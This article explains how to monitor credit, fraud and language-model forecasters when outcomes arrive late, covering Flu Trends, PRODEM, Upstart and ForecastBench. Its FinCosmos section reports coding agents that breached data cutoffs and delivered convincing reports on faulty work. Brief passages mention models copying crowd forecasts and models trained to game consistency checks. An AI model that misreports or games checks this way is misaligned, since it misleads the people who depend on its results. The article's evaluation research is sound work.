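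Lazer and colleagues describe two reasons for the failure. Google had searched 50 million terms for the best matches to 1,152 official data points, so some terms were likely to match by chance. Its engineers removed odd matches, such as searches about high-school basketball, which has the same season as flu. But the original model still missed the 2009 pandemic, which didn't follow the usual season.

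The other likely reason is that Google kept changing its search page. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches even if no more people were ill. The lender's proxy could shift similarly if the lender redesigned its application form.

Santillana and colleagues (2014) proposed choosing the search terms automatically and updating the model every week as new CDC figures arrived. Google announced changes to Flu Trends in October 2013, but *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer et al., 2014) reported that it still appeared to have problems the following season.

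The lender can't recalibrate its proxy every week. With a two-week delay, the flu forecasters had about 54 non-overlapping tests in 108 weeks, while the lender, with a 13-month delay, has four in five years. Old outcomes are also less useful to the lender, because much more can change in 13 months than in two weeks. A good proxy could therefore help the lender more than it helped the flu forecasters, but the lender will find it much harder to identify one.

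### A second model that predicts errors

A proxy designed to track a model's errors should be more useful than a general measure of drift. PRODEM, which Akshay Sethi and four colleagues developed at Mastercard in India, trains a second model to predict when a fraud model will be wrong. Solozobov's reference list credits the method to three other researchers, but the paper's first page names Sethi's team.

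The method works like this:

1. Give the second model the same inputs as the fraud model. For card payments, these include risk scores, the merchant, the type of transaction and the card's recent and past use.
2. Train it on cases with known outcomes, both to imitate the fraud model's score and to estimate the probability that its decision is wrong. The second model can be larger and slower, because it doesn't have to decide on payments as they happen.
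3. For new cases, count each flagged payment with a high error probability as wrongly flagged, and each unflagged payment with a high error probability as missed fraud.
4. Raise an alarm if the number of wrongly flagged payments, or their ratio to correctly flagged ones, rises more than 25% above its starting level, or if the share of fraud caught, by value, falls more than 25% below it.

Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on two nine-month datasets, one of a large card issuer's payments (more than 3 million a month) and one covering about 5 million accounts. They trained the fraud models on months 1 and 2 and the second models on month 3, then tested on months 4 to 9. About two-thirds of the errors PRODEM predicted were real, and it found about two-thirds of all errors. For the best simpler method, both figures were about half. On both datasets, PRODEM raised an alarm in the fourth test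 month, one or two months before any of the four comparison methods.

The table compares the actual and estimated changes between the first and last test months. The last column gives the value of b that would have made an anchored estimate correct.

| | Actual change | Estimated change | b needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments wrongly flagged | +201% | +170% | 1.2 |
| Accounts wrongly flagged | +173% | +144% | 1.2 |
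| Fraud value caught, payments | −56% | −34% | 1.6 |
| Fraud value caught, accounts | −32% | −51% | 0.6 |

The same b would have worked on both datasets for wrongly flagged cases. But PRODEM's estimate of the value of fraud caught was much too mild on one dataset and much too severe on the other, so experience with the payments model would have been a poor guide to the accounts model.

An operator also couldn't calculate the fraud-value estimate as the paper defines it, because the formula divides by the true amount of fraud in the recent data, which nobody knows until the outcomes arrive. The count of wrongly flagged cases doesn't have this problem.

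The test's timing is also optimistic. The second model learns from month 3's outcomes, but Sethi and colleagues say outcomes usually take one to six months to arrive. The alarm came in month 7, so in real use it would have been possible only if all of month 3's outcomes had arrived within about four months. With a six-month delay, they would have arrived at the end of the test.

Both fraud models became much worse during the evaluation, so the results don't show how often PRODEM would raise an alarm about a stable model. The comparison with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also puzzling. With a 1% threshold and 3 million payments a month, that test would normally raise an alarm over trivial changes, but the version Sethi and colleagues used raised none until the sixth and last month.

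PRODEM may still be a good proxy for changes that show up in the inputs. But if fraudsters found a new method that looked like ordinary spending, the second model would keep predicting the errors it learned about in month 3.

### A score for the quality of the evidence

Solozobov combines signals in a different way. The result is a score from 0 to 1 for how good the evidence about a model is, and not an estimate of how well the model works:

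score = gate × (0.2 × completeness + 0.3 × freshness + 0.3 × reliability + 0.2 × representativeness)

Completeness is the share of recent decisions with known outcomes. Freshness starts at 1 and falls by about 2% a day as the newest outcomes get older. Reliability is the model's F1 score, and representativeness is how closely the current inputs match earlier ones. The gate reduces the total when completeness or reliability falls below a minimum. A score of 0.8 or more means the evidence is sufficient, and a score below 0.5 means it is insufficient.

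Until outcomes arrive, a proxy version of the score estimates reliability and representativeness from changes in the inputs, the predicted scores and the model's uncertainty. Solozobov tested it on 590,540 card transactions, using one 30-day window as a reference and the next five for monitoring. Solozobov added random noise to three inputs, changed some of the recorded outcomes, or did both. The last three columns show results for the fifth window.

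| Artificial change | Windows in which the proxy score detected it | Model's F1 | Proxy score | Score from true outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.142 | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Inputs only | 5 of 5 | 0.123 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Inputs and outcomes | 5 of 5 | 0.041 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Outcomes only | 0 of 5 | 0.008 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The failure in the last row was certain from the start, because the inputs and predictions were exactly the same as with no change.

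The perfect detection of input drift is less impressive than it looks. Solozobov counted a detection when the proxy score was more than 0.05 below its value for the same window without the artificial change. An operator can't make this comparison because they have no unchanged copy of the data. The first window counted as a correct detection even though the noise did not lower F1, which was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it.

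An operator would have to use the 0.5 minimum instead. The proxy score fell below it in the second window when only the inputs changed, in the third when both changed, and in the fourth when nothing changed. The warning came one window later for the combined change than for the input change alone, although the combined change did much more damage to the model.

Solozobov gives no false-alarm rate. With no artificial change, the proxy score was below 0.5 in the last two windows. Solozobov treats both readings as correct because the outcomes had become older and less complete, so an alarm can count as correct even when the model is working well.

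In a separate simulation without drift, the score was already 0.418 after 60 days. It was low partly because the model was deliberately simple and had an F1 of only 0.133 in the reference window. Even on day 0, with every outcome known and the inputs unchanged, the score would have been about 0.66, so the evidence could never have counted as sufficient. Solozobov had already lowered the minimum reliability from the usual 0.7 to 0.15 to suit the model.

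Solozobov also chose the weights by judgement, and they affect the score. On the real transactions after 60 days, the score from true outcomes was 0.41. With the same evidence, giving 40% each to completeness and representativeness and 10% each to the other two would have raised it to 0.57, above the minimum.

The lender's score would be 0 every month, because none of that month's loans has a final outcome and a completeness of 0 makes the whole score 0. The lender would do better to show the ingredients separately: the age of its newest outcomes, the share of loans that have outcomes, and the change in inputs. A combined score also can't be checked later. In January 2028 the lender can compare its recall estimate of 57% with realised recall, but it will have nothing to compare with a score of 0.41.

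### Reacting too strongly at Upstart

Fast signals can also do harm if a lender reacts to them too strongly. Upstart is an American company whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), its index of economic risk rose slightly in July and August of that year, and its model responded by approving fewer applicants and charging higher interest. The conversion rate fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third, and the index then fell back.

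Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, said the model was "maybe overreacting", and that this was better than underreacting. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, attributed part of the change to the model's design and to sampling variation. He expected better calibration to halve the unwanted monthly swings in conversion that calibration causes.

The model may not explain the whole fall in the conversion rate. Upstart (2025) defines that rate as the number of loans made divided by the number of genuine rate requests, so it also falls when borrowers turn down an offer. The company began including home loan requests that quarter, which could account for up to half a point of the 3.3-point fall. At the earlier conversion rate, the same number of requests would have produced roughly 60,000 to 70,000 more loans.

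An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found Upstart's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. Upstart made $2.9 billion in new loans, while analysts had expected $3.3 billion, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). Upstart's shares fell by 14.8%.

So far, the loans from that quarter seem to be doing well. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) does not include the third quarter of 2025 among the quarters whose personal loans the company expected, as of June 2026, to miss their target returns. Those quarters were the last three of 2023 and the first and last of 2024. Upstart (2026) also reported that loans from each of the eight quarters before the fourth quarter of 2025 had returned at least 6.23 percentage points more than US government bonds.

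Both are the company's own figures, and the returns on such recent loans must depend partly on forecasts. Independent evidence takes longer to arrive. In one review of bonds backed by Upstart loans, the rating agency KBRA left out two bond issues from 2025 because they were less than six months old.

Good returns wouldn't show whether the tightening was a mistake. Loans to safer borrowers at higher interest rates ought to do well, and nobody will learn how the applicants Upstart turned away would have repaid. In terms of the anchored estimate, the model in effect gave a large b to a signal that soon reversed. With a smaller b, Upstart would have made more loans in 2025, but losses would have been larger if the economy had really been getting worse.

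### Choosing what to do

The lender can limit both kinds of mistake by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. A change in a proxy justifies steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as having staff check a few hundred applications or capping the size of new loans for a month. Replacing the model should normally wait for outcomes. Broken data is an exception, because engineers can often confirm the fault within hours. Requiring a signal to last for two months would reduce false alarms from random noise, but it wouldn't have helped Upstart, whose index rose in both July and August.

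The lender also has to consider what it would use instead. If its only alternative is an old scorecard with a recall of 50%, a fall in the model's recall from 60% to 57% is no reason to switch. The change that hurt the model may have hurt the scorecard too, so the lender should compare them on the same recent loans, using whatever early outcomes it has.

The table lists common patterns, starting with those that need the mildest response. "Early outcomes" means results for open cohorts, which the lender compares with earlier cohorts at the same age.

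| Pattern | Likely causes | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All signals normal | Sound model, or a change that no signal can detect yet | Continue, with random audits where outcomes already exist |
| Inputs changed, early outcomes normal | Harmless drift, or harm that has not had time to appear | Review the groups that have grown, and keep lending |
| More disagreement with the challenger, other signals normal | Refit of the challenger, or a risk that only one model detects | Run the old challenger on the same loans, and compare early defaults among disputed ones |
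| Default rate up in matured cohorts, recall and specificity steady | Prevalence shift | Recalibrate the probabilities and review the threshold, but keep the model |
| Inputs normal, early defaults up | Concept drift, a general rise in risk, or the same defaults happening sooner | Check the timing of defaults, and cap new loans until six-month results arrive |
| Inputs changed, estimated recall down, early outcomes worse | New kinds of borrower that the model handles badly | Have staff decide on the affected groups, and start a refit |
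| Matured recall down, proxies normal | Concept drift that began more than a year ago | Stop relying on those proxies, restrict automatic approvals and refit |
| Sudden jump in blank or identical inputs | Broken data feed | Suspend the model for affected applications until engineers repair the feed |
| Matured recall below the lender's limit, early outcomes of newer cohorts just as bad | Lasting failure of the model | Withdraw the model, and use the best tested alternative or manual decisions |

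## How can a language model be monitored when its answers can be checked only later?

The lender might also ask a language model how likely unemployment is to pass 6% within a year, to help decide how much to set aside for losses. Forecasting is the clearest case of late outcomes for a language model, because the answer doesn't exist until the question resolves (the event happens or the deadline passes).

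The lender's credit model answers the same question 10,000 times a month, but the language model's forecasting questions all differ, so a worse average score may only mean that the questions got harder. The lender also doesn't train the language model. The provider chooses its training data and decides when to replace it.

### Scoring forecasts that have not resolved

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models only on questions whose answers nobody knows when the models submit their forecasts. A new set of questions comes out every two weeks. Half the questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The other half, such as whether riots in the Philippines will increase, come from public data series. For each data question, a model gives up to eight forecasts, for dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead,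 and the benchmark scores each one when its date arrives.

To give earlier results on market questions, the original design compared each forecast with the crowd's forecast from the previous day until the real answer arrived. Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance and the crowd gives it 20%. The model's interim score is (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01. Its final Brier score will be 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the crowd is calibrated:

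expected final score = (f − c)² + c(1 − c)

Here f is the model's forecast and c is the crowd's. In the example, the expected final score is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. The interim score is only the first term. The second term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so leaving it out doesn't change the expected ranking.

The weakness of this method is that no forecast can score better than the crowd's until the question resolves, so a model with better information would look worse than one that copied the crowd. Some models do copy the crowd. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 led all the language models on market questions. Its prompt had included the market's forecasts, and its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

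### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score to compare forecasters who answered different questions. For data questions, it estimates difficulty from all forecasters' results, adjusting for each forecaster's skill. For market questions in its main ranking, it uses the Brier score of the market's forecast on the day the models' forecasts were due.

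The human standard comes from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Thirty-nine of them answered a set of questions in July 2024, and two years later only 57 of its 90 market questions had resolved. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that the superforecasters' Brier score on those 57 was 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173. The benchmark converts such scores into an index:

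index = 100 × (1 − √(C + adjusted score))

C is the average difficulty of all resolved market questions. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one that always predicted 50% would score about 50.

This index can fall even when a forecaster hasn't changed. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in 2024, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Dominus found that their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173 while C rose by 37% because the newly resolved questions were harder. Anyone who uses the benchmark to monitor a model should track the adjusted score, or compare only index values from the same date.

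### Where models stand against people

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first among AI entries. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind are also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. These are the index values for market questions in August, as Dominus calculated or reported them:

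| Forecaster | Index |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark's own models, without the market's forecast | 51.5 |
| Benchmark's own models, shown the market's forecast | 68.1 |
| Copying the market's forecast | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

A model can get most of a respectable score from the market forecast in its prompt. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison puts the entries at a slight disadvantage, because it uses the market's forecast on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompts.

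The human comparison is also old. The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate through models that answered overlapping sets of questions. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a more direct comparison from the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

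Both results may have little bearing on the questions a particular user asks. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the point follows from ForecastBench's design. A new model joins the main ranking after 50 days, when none of its data forecasts for 90 days or more can have resolved. A lender that wants forecasts a year ahead would rely on a record of forecasts for a week or a month. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question how far the models' skill carries over to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

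### Checking probabilities against each other

Some mistakes are visible immediately. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that unemployment will pass 6% next year and, asked separately, an 80% chance that it won't. These add up to 120% instead of 100%. Someone who used them as prices for two bets, each paying $1 if it won, would spend 40 cents on one and 80 cents on the other. Exactly one bet would pay out, so they would lose 20 cents whatever happened.

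Other checks work in the same way. An event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December. The chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. ForecastBench originally required probabilities for all four combinations of outcomes for two events, which must add up to 100%.

Paleka and colleagues (2024) automated this process in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their system generates related questions, prompts the model for a probability on each, and measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. They compared these measurements with Brier scores on questions whose answers were known, and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

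An inconsistency proves that the model could have done better. In the unemployment example, lowering both probabilities by ten points gives 30% and 70%:

| | Average Brier score before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment passes 6% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| It doesn't | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The correction improves the score by 0.01 whether or not the event happens. But the event's outcome changes the score by 0.40, so even a large inconsistency accounts for only a small part of the possible error.

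Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and its opposite passes the first check perfectly. So does a model that, just before a recession, gives a 2% chance that unemployment will pass 6% and a 98% chance that it won't, even though 2% is far too low. A provider could also train a model to pass the checks without making its forecasts any better.

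A correlation between consistency and accuracy across different models is also weak evidence about how one model behaves over time. Stronger models may be both more consistent and more accurate, but one model could become less accurate after an economic shock and stay just as consistent. A sudden rise in consistency violations is a reason for the lender to investigate, but a steady low level is little evidence that this year's forecasts are right.

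### Why past questions mislead

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats forecasting unresolved questions and waiting for the answers as the gold standard. Testing a model on questions that have already resolved would be much quicker, but the paper explains why the results are hard to trust.

The answer may have been in the model's training data. Karger and colleagues note that a provider's stated training cutoff is usually an estimate, and that later stages of training can add newer information. A model can also find the answer through a search engine. Limiting the search to pages dated before the forecast may not help, because a page can keep its original date after someone updates it. Point-in-time joins solve this problem for tables, but most websites don't keep their old versions.

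The choice of questions can reveal answers too. The Mars question can resolve as "yes" on any day before 2030, but as "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a website has 100 such questions, each with a 20% chance of a "yes" spread evenly over five years. After one year, about four have resolved, all of them "yes". A model that predicts "yes" every time would then score well on a test of resolved questions. The lender's results are biased in the same way when it counts early defaults but not the borrowers who are still paying.

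### Measuring the effect of later text

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, to find out how much a model's knowledge of later events inflates test results. Each learned from about 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from web pages collected up to its cutoff year. They selected pages by collection date because a page collected in 2015 can't describe events in 2016. They also used each year's own pages to build the examples that taught the models to follow instructions, because examples written by newer models could have introduced later knowledge.

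The models then labelled 61,290 news headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The fair test used the model from the year before each headline. The biased test used the 2024 model for every headline from 2014 to 2024. The table shows the Sharpe ratio from buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news. PIT is a larger series of dated models from another team.

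| Model | Fair test | Biased test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, basic version | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT, trained to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| PIT, basic version | 3.37 | 3.52 |

Yan and colleagues also isolated the part of the 2024 model's labels that differed from the fair ones. With the fair label held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in this difference was associated with a next-day return 0.264 percentage points higher (t = 10.65, far beyond chance). That figure measures how useful the extra information was, not how much the whole test exaggerated returns. For the labels as a whole, the return per standard deviation rose from 0.283 to 0.330 percentage points, or about 17%.

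Some of that gain may come from interpreting the headlines better rather than from remembering events, since the 2024 model also scored slightly higher than the 2013 model on general language tests (41.8 against 39.4). Yan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because every model had the same amount of training and the fair results for PIT were stable after 2014.

The bias could be much larger on other tasks. A model must have memorized a lot to recall how one company's shares moved on one day, but almost any recent model can name the winner of the last American election. The lender also can't use a dated model to measure how well its own, far larger model forecasts. The dated model shows only that a test on past events can overstate forecasting skill, and roughly by how much on one task.

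### Agents that gather their own data

An agent, a language model that searches the web and runs code by itself, can add leaks of its own. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FinCosmos*, asked four coding agents to build and test share-trading strategies. A simulated investor stated the last date from which the agents could use data, and the agents had to find the data and respect the limit themselves. Programs then checked the files they delivered:

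1. Every row of data must have a date no later than the cutoff. A single later row fails the session.
2. Every trade must take place on a later date than the signal that triggered it.
3. Any company accounts behind a trade must have been public by then.
4. The list of trades must reproduce the returns in the agent's report.

The agents passed the first check in 55 of 120 sessions, the second in 63 and the last in none. An agent that delivered no data to check also failed, so a failed session didn't necessarily contain a leak. A language model without tools, which couldn't collect data, failed the first check in all 30 of its sessions. In addition, 70% of the agents' turns hit a five-minute time limit.

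The reports looked convincing even when the work was wrong. The simulated investor was satisfied in 35 sessions, and all 35 failed at least one of the benchmark's required checks. In 15 of them, the agent had used data from after the cutoff or traded before its signal. A second language model that graded the sessions would have accepted 17 of the 35. It agreed closely with human experts on the text it could read, but the faults were in the files.

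A version of one agent that kept notes between sessions and received the graders' feedback eventually passed all ten tasks, taking a median of 34.5 attempts per task.

The lender could run similar checks on its own agents the day they deliver their work, without waiting for outcomes. The checks would show whether an agent followed the rules, but not whether its forecasts will be right. Like the leak tests described earlier, they would also miss a figure with a wrong date.

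### When the provider changes the model

Suppose the lender starts asking for one-year forecasts in January 2027, and the provider replaces the model in July. The first forecasts resolve by January 2028, when the model that made them has been gone for six months. The lender has the same problem when it refits its credit model every year, but it can keep the old version of that model running and test the new one on loans it left out of training. It can't leave anything out of a provider's training data. Each new version has usually been trained on more recent text than the last, so more of the lender's resolved questions become useless for testing it.

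A forecasting system can also change while the underlying model stays the same. Between January and July 2026, Cassi AI improved how its system searches for and organises information. The name of its leading ForecastBench entry includes a date, 10 May 2026, so that the entry's record isn't mixed with those of other versions.

A lender can do much the same for itself. With every forecast, it should store the model's exact version, the prompt, the documents the model found and the date. Before switching versions, it should ask both the same open questions on the same day and score them as the answers arrive. If it asked the new version a month later, that version would have access to an extra month of news. If the difference between the two versions' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the lender needs about 400 independent questions to measure the average difference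 to within 0.01.

To catch changes the provider doesn't announce, the lender can ask the model a fixed set of questions every week, with the same saved documents and search turned off. It should ask each question several times, because the model's answers vary by chance. If the average answers suddenly change, something in the system has probably changed, but the lender can tell whether it got better or worse only from questions whose outcomes are known.

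US banks have to work out such routines largely for themselves, since the April 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. Examiners will probably still ask how a bank tests and monitors these systems, according to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.
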